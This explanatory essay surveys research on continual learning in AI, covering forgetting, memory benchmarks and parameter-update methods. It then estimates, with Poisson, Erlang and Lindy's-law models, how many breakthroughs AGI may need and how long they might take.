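Researchers disagree about what counts as continual learning. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Parth Asawa, a PhD student at Berkeley, defines it as "sample-efficient online learning that's stable over long horizons". A sample-efficient system needs few examples, and an online one learns as they arrive. Asawa counts learning through context, notes or changes to the system's parameters, while others accept only changes to the parameters. For a forecaster, whether an AI keeps getting better at a job matters more than where it stores what it has learned.

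### Why networks forget

The obvious approach is to keep training the model on what it encounters at work. The classic obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines as a substantial loss of earlier abilities caused by later learning.

Suppose a tiny network predicts the price of a drink. Each input is 1 if the drink contains a particular ingredient and 0 if it doesn't. The parameters a and b both start at 0.

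Price = a × coffee + b × milk

Task A is to learn that coffee with milk costs $4. Both inputs are 1, so training raises both parameters equally, to a = 2 and b = 2. Task B is to learn that black coffee costs $3. The milk input is now 0, so b stays at 2 while training raises a to 3. The network now gets black coffee right, but it predicts $5 for coffee with milk.

The values a = 3 and b = 1 would fit both prices. Training on task B alone doesn't find them, because no example shows that changing a has made the network get task A wrong. Alternating between the two tasks, which researchers call rehearsal or replay, does find them.

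The brain may do something similar. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that barely overlap, while the neocortex learns slowly, more like an artificial network. According to one influential theory, the hippocampus lets the neocortex learn new experiences gradually, mixed in with other experiences.

Forgetting may be a smaller problem for LLMs than it was for the networks in early experiments. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that research in this area spent years on very small models. Larger networks have more capacity, so a change for one task is less likely to disturb another, and pretraining reduces forgetting further. Developers already train LLMs in several very different stages, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the previous one. Old knowledge also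 often survives in a network that seems to have forgotten it, and retraining the last layers can bring it back.

The evidence on model size is mixed, though. *CLaaS* (2026) cites a study in which larger LLMs forgot more, perhaps simply because they had more knowledge to lose. Either way, developers can reduce forgetting with known methods, though with trade-offs, and it is no longer the best argument that a conceptual breakthrough is missing.

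### Why Patel still hires people

Patel's best-known argument compares LLMs with human workers. In a June essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he says he spent over a hundred hours building LLM tools for his podcast, for jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated the models five out of ten. His human editors weren't excellent at first either, but they improved by noticing what worked with the audience, whereas the models were no better after months of his feedback.

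Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next. No instructions would be good enough for a beginner to play Charlie Parker just by reading them. Models do learn within a session. When Patel rewrote a few bad paragraphs of an essay, the model's next suggestions improved, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. Summaries didn't reliably preserve it. Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work because the summary left out the reason for it.

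Patel thought that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. In a later essay, reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he added that AI companies were paying for practice environments to teach models Excel and web browsing, whereas people don't need to rehearse every program they might use. He reasoned that this spending would be pointless if models would soon be able to learn on the job, and that AGI wasn't imminent if they wouldn't.

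That conclusion is too simple. A company might train a model on Excel because its customers want that skill this year, even if it expects the next model to learn by itself. Practice with many programs might also teach a model how to learn new ones.

Ryan Greenblatt, who had GPT-4o write programs for ARC, replied to Patel's first essay that people probably learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could work the same way. He thought AI was worse than people at judging its own work and learned less from each example, but that these were differences of degree and were shrinking. He also thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had yet made this easy to use.

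### How much a model learns from each example

Greenblatt's second point is separate from forgetting. A model could update its parameters every night, forget nothing and still need 10,000 corrections to learn what an editor picks up from five. A child has encountered perhaps 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion word fragments, roughly a hundred thousand times as much. The gap is enormous, although the comparison is unfair to the model, which stores far more facts than any child, and leaves out everything the child sees and touches.

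Sutskever thinks the cause is deep. In November 2025 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours with one who does well after 100. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks models resemble the first. This is close to Chollet's view of skill. Almost everyone accepts that models generalize worse than people, but that doesn't show that fixing it requires a new principle.

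Sutton objects to training on human data at all, and thinks LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* introduces Oak Lab, which Sutton founded with Javed, his former student, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant correction, however much training it had beforehand.

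Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", using the ideas behind a method called continual backprop. The method regularly resets a few of the least useful units in a network, mainly so that the network doesn't lose its ability to learn new things. Sutton's group has shown this loss in experiments, where an ordinary network got 89% right on an early image task but only 77% on the 2,000th. The networks were small, however, and nobody has shown publicly that the method gives a leading LLM the kind of learning Sutton wants. The big world hypothesis is also a better argument for updating AI regularly than for updating it every second, since a tax adviser, for example, can do well with knowledge that is a week old.

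### Byrnes on copying a learner

Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that training on human text can't produce a real continual learner. People keep learning throughout their lives, so it might seem that a good enough imitator of people would do so too. He explains why not with a program that learns the video game *Breakout* from scratch:

1. The program plays a million rounds. After each move it adjusts its parameters, so it gradually goes from hopeless to expert.
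2. A transformer watches all of this and learns to predict the program's next move.
3. Developers freeze the transformer's parameters and let it play.
4. To keep imitating the program, the transformer would have to work out what millions of parameter changes would do, without changing any parameters of its own.

Byrnes thinks step 4 is hopeless in practice. The only realistic way to find out what a large learning algorithm does over millions of steps is to run it, and a system that runs it is no longer learning by imitation.

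In a companion thought experiment, he imagines training an LLM on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting a linear algebra textbook in its context. He predicts that the model couldn't make progress on hard new problems. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and a transformer has only a fixed number of layers to build up that chain before it produces each word. A student, by contrast, would spend weeks changing her brain until the first chapters felt obvious.

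Commenters replied that a model can write down what it has understood and read it back, which removes the limit on the number of steps. Byrnes answered that the notes are just more text to learn from, like a textbook, and the model still has to make sense of them from scratch at every word. One critic agreed that models were bad at this but thought reinforcement learning could teach them to write explanations suited to themselves. He also doubted that automating AI research requires learning a new field, since most of the concepts are already in the training data.

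The mathematics of 2026 is some evidence against Byrnes's prediction. A 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis must rest on many intermediate results that were not in any training text. But Lean guarantees that each result is safe to use, so the model may not have needed the deep understanding Byrnes has in mind.

Byrnes's main argument is narrower than its title suggests. It doesn't rule out LLMs that keep learning through ordinary training after deployment, and he expects real continual learning to look like a learning algorithm that changes parameters. He says he isn't arguing that LLMs can't reach superintelligence. If he is right, developers can't get continual learning from pretraining alone and have to add it. His argument doesn't settle whether existing algorithms are good enough for that.

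### The workarounds

Kokotajlo thinks AI could automate most AI research despite its weaknesses in continual learning and data efficiency. His AI Futures Project post suggests four substitutes for human-like learning:

- **The whole fleet:** if each of 100,000 copies learns from one case a day, the developer collects 100,000 cases a day, which could make up for learning little from each.
- **File systems used as memory:** an agent can keep far more notes than fit in its context and look up what it needs.
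- **Regular weight updates:** developers can keep training the model on recent work. *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, imagines them doing this weekly and later daily.
- **New training environments:** when a model is bad at something, developers or the model itself can quickly build practice problems and train on them.

He adds that once AI speeds up research, new paradigms should follow soon. The workarounds would then need to last only until AI helped replace them.

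The fleet helps most when many copies do similar work. A model can learn from the fleet how companies in general keep accounts, but it needs notes or its own updates to learn why a particular client hates pie charts.

Frequent updates already work on a narrow task. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, described how it trained its autocomplete model on whether users accepted the model's suggestions. Cursor could release a new version and collect the data for the next one within two hours. The updated model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. Autocomplete is an unusually easy case, because feedback arrives within seconds and in huge quantities.

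### How well AI learns from notes

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much agents benefit from experience. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing names and inconsistent price formats. An agent that learns the layout should need fewer queries as it goes along. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so the agent must work out which of its knowledge is out of date.

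They ran each system twice, once with its memory intact and once with a reset after every question. The score is

Gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of the 60 points it could still have gained, or 25%. Subtracting the score without memory keeps a model from doing well just because it was strong to begin with, and dividing by the remaining points adjusts for strong models having less room to improve.

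| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole history in context | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| Company's own coding agent | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| Notepad | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | – | 20.2% |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | – | 8.6% |

The best system achieved only a quarter of the available gain, by remembering everything. Memory software mostly didn't help, though some of the differences are within the margin of error. Asawa described an agent that, when forecasting bed frame sales, guessed too high, then too low, then returned to its first guess instead of trying something in between. The tests lasted only tens of questions, and none of the systems changed its parameters.

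Notes can also raise an agent's success rate without making it reliable. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent built on Mistral Large, with frozen parameters, attempted 97 tasks. Its average success rate was 6.4% without memory, 10.3% with stored experience and 17.0% with stored instructions, but the share of tasks it solved in all four attempts stayed at 3.1%. With instructions, the agent retained only 65% of the solutions it had found, so a system can forget even when its parameters don't change. Its success rate rose to 28.9% when it used a memory built by Claude Sonnet instead, which suggests that much of the problem was the quality of the notes.

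If so, better models should learn better without any new kind of memory, and there is recent evidence that they do. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has models play an obscure board game with up to 21 objectives to complete. Each model gets eight practice games and two scored games, and can carry specific lessons from one game to the next only through its notes. Epoch AI then compares the higher of the model's two scores with its higher score when it gets no practice games.

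In July 2026, practice either made no measurable difference to models' scores or lowered them. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing five more objectives with practice in one version of the test, and other leading models were completing two or three more. Frontier models now score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best, although their scores also reflect skill they had before the first game. According to an outside audit, the set-up made learning harder than necessary, so the models may be capable of more.

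### Putting experience into the parameters

Test-time training lets a model train on new material while someone is using it. In December 2025 Arnuv Tandon and colleagues published a version for long documents. As the model reads a passage, it predicts each next word and adjusts some of its parameters to reduce its errors, which partly stores the passage in the network. An earlier training stage gives it starting parameters that are easy to adjust this way. With three billion parameters, the model benefited from longer documents as much as an ordinary transformer did and ran 2.7 times as fast on documents of 128,000 tokens, but it was much worse at finding one exact detail in a long text. It also returns to its starting parameters for each new document, so the method is more an alternative to a long context window than a way to learn a job.

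Titans, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google introduced at the end of 2024, puts a small memory network inside the model. The memory changes with each piece of text:

New memory = (1 − α) × old memory + update

Titans updates its memory more when the memory predicted the text badly, and each update carries over some of the surprise from the text just before. The model also controls how much it forgets. In tests that hid facts in very long texts, Titans beat much larger models, including GPT-4, and could handle more than two million tokens. These tests measured recall, and a system can remember where a fact was without getting better at any task.

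Nested Learning (2025), from some of the same researchers, comes closer to removing the division between short-term context and permanent parameters. Its model, Hope, has a series of memory blocks that update at different speeds. Fast blocks follow the current text, and slow ones keep information that stays useful for longer. With 1.3 billion parameters, Hope did better than a standard transformer at predicting text and answering common-sense questions, and slightly better than Titans. These results are encouraging, but the model was tiny by 2026 standards and the tests didn't cover months of work.

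Other methods leave the LLM's design unchanged. In context distillation, developers train a model to answer as if a document were in its prompt, even when it isn't. Doc-to-LoRA, which the Japanese company Sakana AI published in February 2026, skips most of that training. A second network reads the document and immediately produces a small set of adjustments to the LLM's parameters. Byrnes thinks this is a clever idea but not real continual learning, because it doesn't let a model keep building new concepts on earlier ones for years.

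### Missing idea, engineering problem or cost

Getting a model to remember a client's preferences, or how a company's database works, now looks mostly like an engineering problem. Models are getting better at it with plain notes, and developers know several ways to move the contents of those notes into a model's parameters.

Cost explains part of the delay. A company can serve many customers at once with a single set of parameters, but not if every customer's model has learned something different. Small add-ons like those from Doc-to-LoRA make it cheaper to serve these different models. Companies also test a model before they release it, and one that changes every day would need constant retesting. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* suggests that combining notes, retrieval and distillation might be enough, and that practical limits like these might be holding continual learning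 back, but it doesn't rule out that something more fundamental has to change.

The best candidate for a missing idea is a way for systems to learn from about as few examples as a person needs, with each thing they learn making the next easier to learn. Asawa suspects this will require training models from scratch, with an early stage that teaches them how to learn before they train on internet data. He compares today's models to a three-year-old who knows everything but can't learn anything new, though the *Earthborne Rangers* results suggest this comparison is already too harsh. Nobody has shown at large scale that his alternative works.

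Patel expects gradual progress. In December 2025 he predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies would release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. Short tests provide little evidence about whether he is right, because an employee keeps improving over hundreds or thousands of tasks. Epoch AI tried giving models 18 games of *Earthborne Rangers* instead of 10 and stopped because the extra practice made little difference, but people can need dozens of games to master it.

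## How many breakthroughs remain

World models, systematic reasoning, efficient learning and continual learning are four candidates for what AI is missing, but they may not require four separate breakthroughs. Hassabis has said several times that AGI may need only one or two more breakthroughs.

In a January interview with Kantrowitz (2026), published as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, Hassabis expected any remaining breakthroughs to concern continual learning, memory, more efficient use of the context window, or long-term reasoning and planning. He said that scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but if pushed he would bet against it. By late April he was less sure that any breakthrough was needed. In Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, he put the chance that big ideas are still missing at about 50-50, and said that if they are, "I don't think it's more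 than one or two." Otherwise, existing techniques would reach AGI with incremental innovation. In October he cut his forecast for AGI to two or three years, though 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports that his company still has several technical limits to overcome.

Hassabis seems to have very large ideas in mind. TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, a summary of another interview, compares them to the transformer. His standard for AGI is also higher than most. It requires physical skill and every cognitive ability that any human has shown, including the ability to come up with a theory like general relativity. An AI that can do nearly all ordinary cognitive work might require fewer breakthroughs.

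### Other people's numbers

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gave a similar estimate in December 2022. In a comment under his post *The Plan 2022 Update*, he wrote that deep learning was about "one transformer-level paradigm shift away from human-level AGI". If the next models improved on those of 2022 by as much as the 2022 models had improved on the ones before transformers, he would expect them to be at least as capable as people. This extrapolation rests on his impression of how big the steps are and doesn't depend on any view about what is missing.

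It is hard to say how well Wentworth's estimate has held up. The obvious candidate for his shift is the training of reasoning models, which began to show results in 2024. He had noted that transformers took two or three years to look impressive, so if reasoning models count, it is slightly too early to call him wrong. If they don't count, AGI is still one shift away, even though AI has gone from the first version of ChatGPT to helping Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis. Because the number of remaining shifts can stay at one through that much progress, it is a poor measure of how far away AGI is.

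Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an audience in Cambridge in November 2023 that AGI would need another breakthrough, because pushing LLMs further wouldn't be enough. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model in between, so he may have thought the breakthrough had arrived.

The best-known critics tend to list abilities or stages instead of counting ideas. Marcus set out four steps in 2020 and thinks the field has taken the first. LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that LLMs lacked an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. Sutskever points to one deep problem, that models generalise much worse than people, without saying how many ideas it would take to fix it.

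### Russell's list, seven years later

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made one of the more useful lists, because it is specific and old enough to check. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he named four areas that needed conceptual breakthroughs:

1. understanding language, and the common sense that goes with it
2. cumulative learning, in which a system builds new concepts and theories on what it has already learned
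3. discovering high-level actions, so that a plan can consist of steps like "book a flight" instead of individual muscle movements
4. managing mental activity, which means deciding what is worth thinking about and for how long

Developers have largely solved the first, mostly by scaling the transformer, which was already two years old when the book came out. They have made a lot of progress on the fourth by using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. These models check their work, abandon approaches that aren't working and spend longer on harder problems.

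The second breakthrough, which is close to what people now call continual learning, is still mostly open, although in mathematics AI can build on libraries of checked proofs. The third is half done. Agents routinely divide a software project into parts and work through them, but the robots that ran V-JEPA 2 needed people to supply photographs of the intermediate stages.

Russell was right that AI needed all four abilities, but he probably overestimated how many new ideas they would take. Developers have since made great progress on at least two of them with at most one new breakthrough, reasoning training, and it is debatable whether that counts as one. Anyone who estimates the number of missing ideas by counting missing abilities could make the same mistake.

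### What the AAAI survey asked

People who doubt that AGI is near often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society for AI. A panel of 24 researchers, led by AAAI president Francesca Rossi, surveyed 475 AI researchers for a March 2025 report on the future of the field (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). Respondents judged how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to lead to AGI, and 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". About two-thirds of respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies (*Teun van der Weij's Shortform*).

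The panel's survey is good evidence that doubts about scaling go well beyond a few famous critics. It is weaker evidence about what researchers at the leading companies think, since the sample was mostly academic. It is also getting old, because the panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new, and "current approaches" would cover much more today.

The question was also only about whether scaling is sufficient. A respondent who thought AGI needed one more idea, and expected it within two years, would have given the same answer as one who thought it needed ten ideas and a century. Even Hassabis might have answered "unlikely" in January 2026, since he leaned towards thinking a breakthrough was needed. The answer also depends on what people mean by scaling. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he includes innovation in the word, while others use it for the same methods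 with more chips.

Bouchard (2025) mentions the result in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, while arguing that the chance of AGI within seven years is below 0.1%. Byrnes also thinks AGI needs a new paradigm, but replied that LLMs had gone from a paper or two to an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars in seven years.

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists some gaps the panel named: long-term planning, continual learning, a structured memory of past events, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. The list overlaps considerably with Hassabis's. This agreement makes it somewhat more likely that the gaps are real, but it is little help in estimating how many ideas would close them.

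### Counting abilities instead

Another approach is to measure which human abilities AI lacks, rather than count ideas. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It takes ten areas of ability from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each area counts for 10% of the total score, so 100% means AGI. The paper's 33 authors include Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

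| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

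Both models scored zero on the memory storage tests, even though the tasks sound trivial. For example, a model has to recall an address that someone mentioned earlier in the day, or format a balance sheet the way a colleague explained that week.

The 43 points that GPT-5 lacks come from very different problems. Storage accounts for ten and hallucination, the tendency to make up facts, for four. GPT-5 scored zero on both. Another sixteen are for seeing, hearing and remembering images or sounds, and seven are for speed, which includes reaction time and moving a mouse pointer. Better engineering and more data could plausibly provide most of these last 23 points without a conceptual breakthrough. Storage is the strongest candidate for a problem that needs one, which agrees with what researchers say when asked directly.

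The total also depends on choices the psychology doesn't settle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory fixes the areas of ability but not the weights, the rule for combining scores or the conditions for testing memory. If the weakest area set the overall score, for instance, both models would get 0%. If the testers let a model keep notes, it could probably remember an address from the morning. The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult, so a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in mathematics than GPT-5 did.

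Newer models would presumably score higher, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published a year earlier. The total rose by 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, in about two and a half years. Storage contributed nothing to that rise, and the trend in the other nine areas can't be used to predict when it will start to, so the trend can't simply be extended to 100%.

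### What the counts are worth

All these numbers leave out problems that nobody has noticed yet. Russell's list doesn't mention hallucination, probably because a model has to write fluently before its made-up claims become a serious problem. Progress on his first item exposed this weakness, and GPT-5 still loses four points to it on the newer test. So "one or two" is better understood as the number of large gaps known today than as the number that remain.

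A count can also be too high, because one idea may close several gaps. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI* suggests forecasting each missing ability separately, and predicts that most people would then expect AGI later. They might, but the result depends heavily on how they combine the forecasts. Suppose there are five gaps, each with a 70% chance of being closed by 2032. The chance that all five close is about 17% (0.7⁵) if they are independent, but 70% if a single idea would close them all. The true figure is probably in between, since better memory would help with planning but might do nothing for vision.

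Hassabis names at least four unsolved problems, including inconsistent performance, but thinks at most two big ideas are missing. He must expect either that one idea will solve several of these problems or that ordinary research will deal with the rest.

Most of the people who give numbers also have something to gain from them. Just after giving his estimate in January, Hassabis told Kantrowitz that Google's many strong researchers were an advantage because the company could pursue scaling and new ideas at once. "One or two breakthroughs" suits such a company because it makes AGI sound close enough to invest in but too hard for rivals who can only buy chips. LeCun and Sutskever have raised billions of dollars for startups that depend on the present approach being incomplete, and Altman has had to raise even more for a company that scales it. These interests are a reason to give their numbers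 less weight, though LeCun held his view for years before he had a startup to fund.

### A few large insights or many small ones

These numbers reflect an older disagreement about whether AI advances through a few large insights or many small ones. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, debated this at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Their main question was whether one project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world, which is more likely if a single insight accounts for most of the progress.

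Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could be enough. He pointed out that evolution produced humans from the ancestors we share with chimpanzees in a few million years, without redesigning the brain from scratch, and that this enormously expanded what the species could do. Hanson replied that in most fields the value of innovation comes mainly from many small improvements. He also thought an intelligent system would need a huge stock of knowledge, and he admired Cyc, a project in which people had been entering common-sense facts by hand since 1984.

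The development of LLMs partly supports both Yudkowsky's and Hanson's views. An LLM's basic design can be described in a few pages, and people didn't have to type in its knowledge, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But LLMs need a vast amount of knowledge, as Hanson said, and they improved over many versions at several competing companies.

The research on efficiency is divided in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gains to two changes, while Barnett counted 36 innovations. Both findings can be true if there are many ideas but a few matter far more than the rest. Evidence since 2024 somewhat favors Hanson's view, because the rapid gains on ARC-AGI-2 seem to have come mostly from many small improvements.

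If Hanson is right about what remains, counting breakthroughs is the wrong approach. Hundreds of improvements could remain, none of which would look decisive, and progress would be fairly steady because unexpectedly quick progress on some would offset delays to others. If Yudkowsky is right, a count of one or two makes sense, but one hard problem could hold up transformative AI. Hassabis gives even odds to whether a big idea is needed or incremental work will be enough, which favors neither view.

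## How long a breakthrough takes to arrive: models of the wait

Even if Hassabis is right that AGI needs at most two more big ideas, his count gives no dates. Forecasters who want one usually look at how often AI has had breakthroughs before, much as an insurer estimates the risk of a flood from past floods. They need a list of past breakthroughs and a model of how breakthroughs arrive. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gave a convenient list in May 2026, covering the main steps on the way to today's LLMs:

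- 1950s: neural networks
- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron, a network with extra layers between input and output
- 2010: modern deep learning
- 2017: the transformer and the LLM
- 2022: RLHF and chatbots
- 2024: chain-of-thought reasoning and test-time compute

### A steady rate

Four of these landmarks fall in the 16 years since 2010, which is a rate of 0.25 a year. The simplest model is a Poisson process, in which breakthroughs arrive at random but at a constant average rate, r. The chance that the next one takes longer than t years is then

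P(wait > t) = e^(−rt)

where e is about 2.718. For five years, rt is 1.25 and e^(−1.25) is 0.29, which leaves a 71% chance of a breakthrough within five years. The average wait is 1/r, or four years.

Suppose AGI needs N breakthroughs, and nobody can start on one until the previous one has arrived. The total wait then follows an Erlang distribution, named after a Danish engineer who studied telephone traffic. The work is finished by time t unless fewer than N breakthroughs have arrived, so

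P(all N by t) = 1 − e^(−rt) × [1 + rt + (rt)²/2! + … + (rt)^(N−1)/(N−1)!]

The terms in the square brackets cover the cases of zero to N − 1 breakthroughs. For at least two breakthroughs in five years, the formula gives 1 − 0.2865 × (1 + 1.25), or 36%.

| Breakthroughs needed, one after another | Average wait | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years | 71% | 92% | 99% |
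| 2 | 8 years | 36% | 71% | 96% |
| 5 | 20 years | 1% | 11% | 56% |

Needing five breakthroughs instead of one makes the average wait five times as long and cuts the chance of finishing within five years from 71% to 1%. Most of the disagreement about AGI in the next few years could therefore come from a small disagreement about how many breakthroughs are missing. The total wait also varies less, relative to its average, when more breakthroughs are needed, because quick ones offset slow ones. The standard deviation is 100% of the average wait for one breakthrough and 45% for five.

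Finding the five ideas one after another, each at a rate of 0.25 a year, takes 20 years on average. If researchers can look for all five at once, with the same rate for each, the average falls to about 9 years. The first idea arrives after 0.8 years on average, because any of the five will do, and the remaining four take a further 1, 1.3, 2 and 4 years. The last idea accounts for more than two-fifths of the total. Searching for all five at once also raises the chance of finding them all within five years from 1% to 18%.

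But this comparison overstates the benefit of parallel work because it assumes an initial combined rate of 1.25 breakthroughs a year, five times the field's rate since 2010. If the whole field can produce only one breakthrough every four years, and researchers move on to the remaining problems as they solve each one, the average wait is still 20 years. Parallel search saves time only if the past rate was low because each idea depended on the one before, rather than because good ideas are rare.

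The next breakthrough may also not supply an ability that AGI still needs. RLHF was a breakthrough for chatbots but did not advance continual learning. If only one breakthrough in three supplies a needed ability, useful breakthroughs arrive at a third of the rate, and the chance of getting one within five years falls from 71% to 34%.

Nobody knows N either, but a forecaster can average over its possible values. If there is a 50% chance that nothing is missing, as Hassabis estimates, and one and two missing ideas are equally likely otherwise, the table implies a 77% chance (0.5 + 0.25 × 71% + 0.25 × 36%) that the field will have every idea it needs within five years. But Hassabis seems to mean ideas as big as the transformer. If only deep learning and the transformer count, the rate is one idea every eight years, and the chance falls to 65%. In both cases, 50 percentage points come from the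 possibility that nothing is missing.

*Views on when AGI comes*, an older forecast, also treats the number of missing insights as unknown. It gives AGI a 3–10% chance in the first 10 to 15 years and 40–45% over the following 45 or so, with a median around 2075. Its author thought the field lacked some of the ideas it needed, but couldn't rule out that the missing ones were only a couple of decades away. An Erlang distribution also starts low and rises later when more than one step remains.

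### When nobody knows the rate

If transformer-sized ideas arrive at a constant, known rate of one every nine years on average, someone who has already waited nine years should still expect to wait nine more, and so should someone who has waited fifty. In practice, a fifty-year wait would convince most people that the rate was lower than they had thought.

To allow for this, forecasters can treat the rate itself as uncertain and describe their beliefs about it with a gamma distribution. This has two settings, k and b, and its average is k/b. Someone who begins with almost no opinion and then sees k breakthroughs in b years ends up with this distribution. Averaging e^(−rt) over all the possible rates gives

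P(wait > t) = (b / (b + t))^k

This falls much more slowly than e^(−rt) for long waits, which statisticians call a heavy tail. If the rate is known to be one every nine years, the chance of waiting more than a century is about 1 in 67,000. If nine years is only an estimate from one past case (k = 1, b = 9), the chance is 9/109, or 8%. The heavy tail comes from the possibility that the true rate is very low.

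Lindy's law is this formula with k = 1 and b equal to t₀, the time already waited:

P(wait > t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so something that has lasted nine years has an even chance of lasting at least nine more. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the same formula in another way. If you come across something at a random moment in its life, the fraction of its life already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It will last more than t more years only if that fraction is below t₀/(t₀ + t), which has probability t₀/(t₀ + t).

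Gott's argument depends on what counts as a random moment. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that many more people wonder when AI will arrive now than did decades ago. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, about half of all the people who ever ask will do so within one doubling time of its arrival. A random person asking would then expect AGI sooner than Lindy's law implies. But there is no rule for deciding who belongs in this group. Counting everyone who ever imagined a thinking machine would give a different doubling time and a different date.

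### Alexander's calculation

Alexander used Lindy's law to answer people who think AGI is far off because it needs a new paradigm. He asked how different from LLMs that paradigm would have to be, as if tracing the last common ancestor of two species. LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong with LLMs and transformers, which would make the missing idea about as big as the transformer. Someone more sceptical might think AGI needs an idea as big as deep learning itself.

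The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so Lindy's law gives an even chance that the next breakthrough of that size will take more than nine years. The chance that it arrives within three years is 1 − 9/12, or 25%. Deep learning was 16 years old, so the same rule gives a median wait of 16 years for a breakthrough of its size and a 25% chance that it arrives within 5.3 years. Alexander rounds the 5.3 to five.

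Many people who expect LLMs to be enough for AGI think it will take roughly three to five years. Alexander concludes that someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should still take the possibility of AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s seriously. He regards Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait because he expects the growing number of researchers, and later AI itself, to speed up the search.

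The same calculation also gives very long waits. By Lindy's law, the next idea as big as the transformer has a 25% chance of taking more than 27 years and a 10% chance of taking more than 81. For an idea as big as deep learning, the figures are 48 and 144 years. The average wait is infinite because a few very long waits outweigh all the rest, so forecasters who use Lindy's law have to give medians. A sceptic who accepts all of Alexander's arithmetic can still say that AGI will probably take longer than nine years, or sixteen, but can't reasonably rule out five.

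### Which landmarks to count

Lindy's law uses only one past event. Counting all four landmarks since 2010 gives k = 4 and b = 16, so the chance of waiting more than five years is (16/21)⁴, or 34%, and the chance of a new landmark within five years is 66%. That is almost twice the chance under Lindy's law of an idea the size of the transformer. The four landmarks include deep learning, which starts the 16-year period, just as Lindy's law counts the transformer. Leaving deep learning out reduces the chance to 56%.

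Treating the rate as unknown makes little difference when there are four past cases to learn from. The chance of one landmark within five years is 66% instead of 71%, and of two, 34% instead of 36%. Extreme outcomes become more likely, though. The chance of five landmarks in five years rises from 0.9% to 2.2%, and the chance of none in twenty years from 0.7% to 3.9%.

The choice of past events makes a far bigger difference:

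| Past events counted | k | b (years) | Next one within 5 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training (2024) | 1 | 2 | 71% | 2 years |
| All four landmarks since 2010 | 4 | 16 | 66% | 3 years |
| Deep learning and the transformer | 2 | 16 | 42% | 7 years |
| The transformer | 1 | 9 | 36% | 9 years |
| All six landmarks since the 1950s | 6 | about 70 | 34% | 9 years |
| Deep learning | 1 | 16 | 24% | 16 years |

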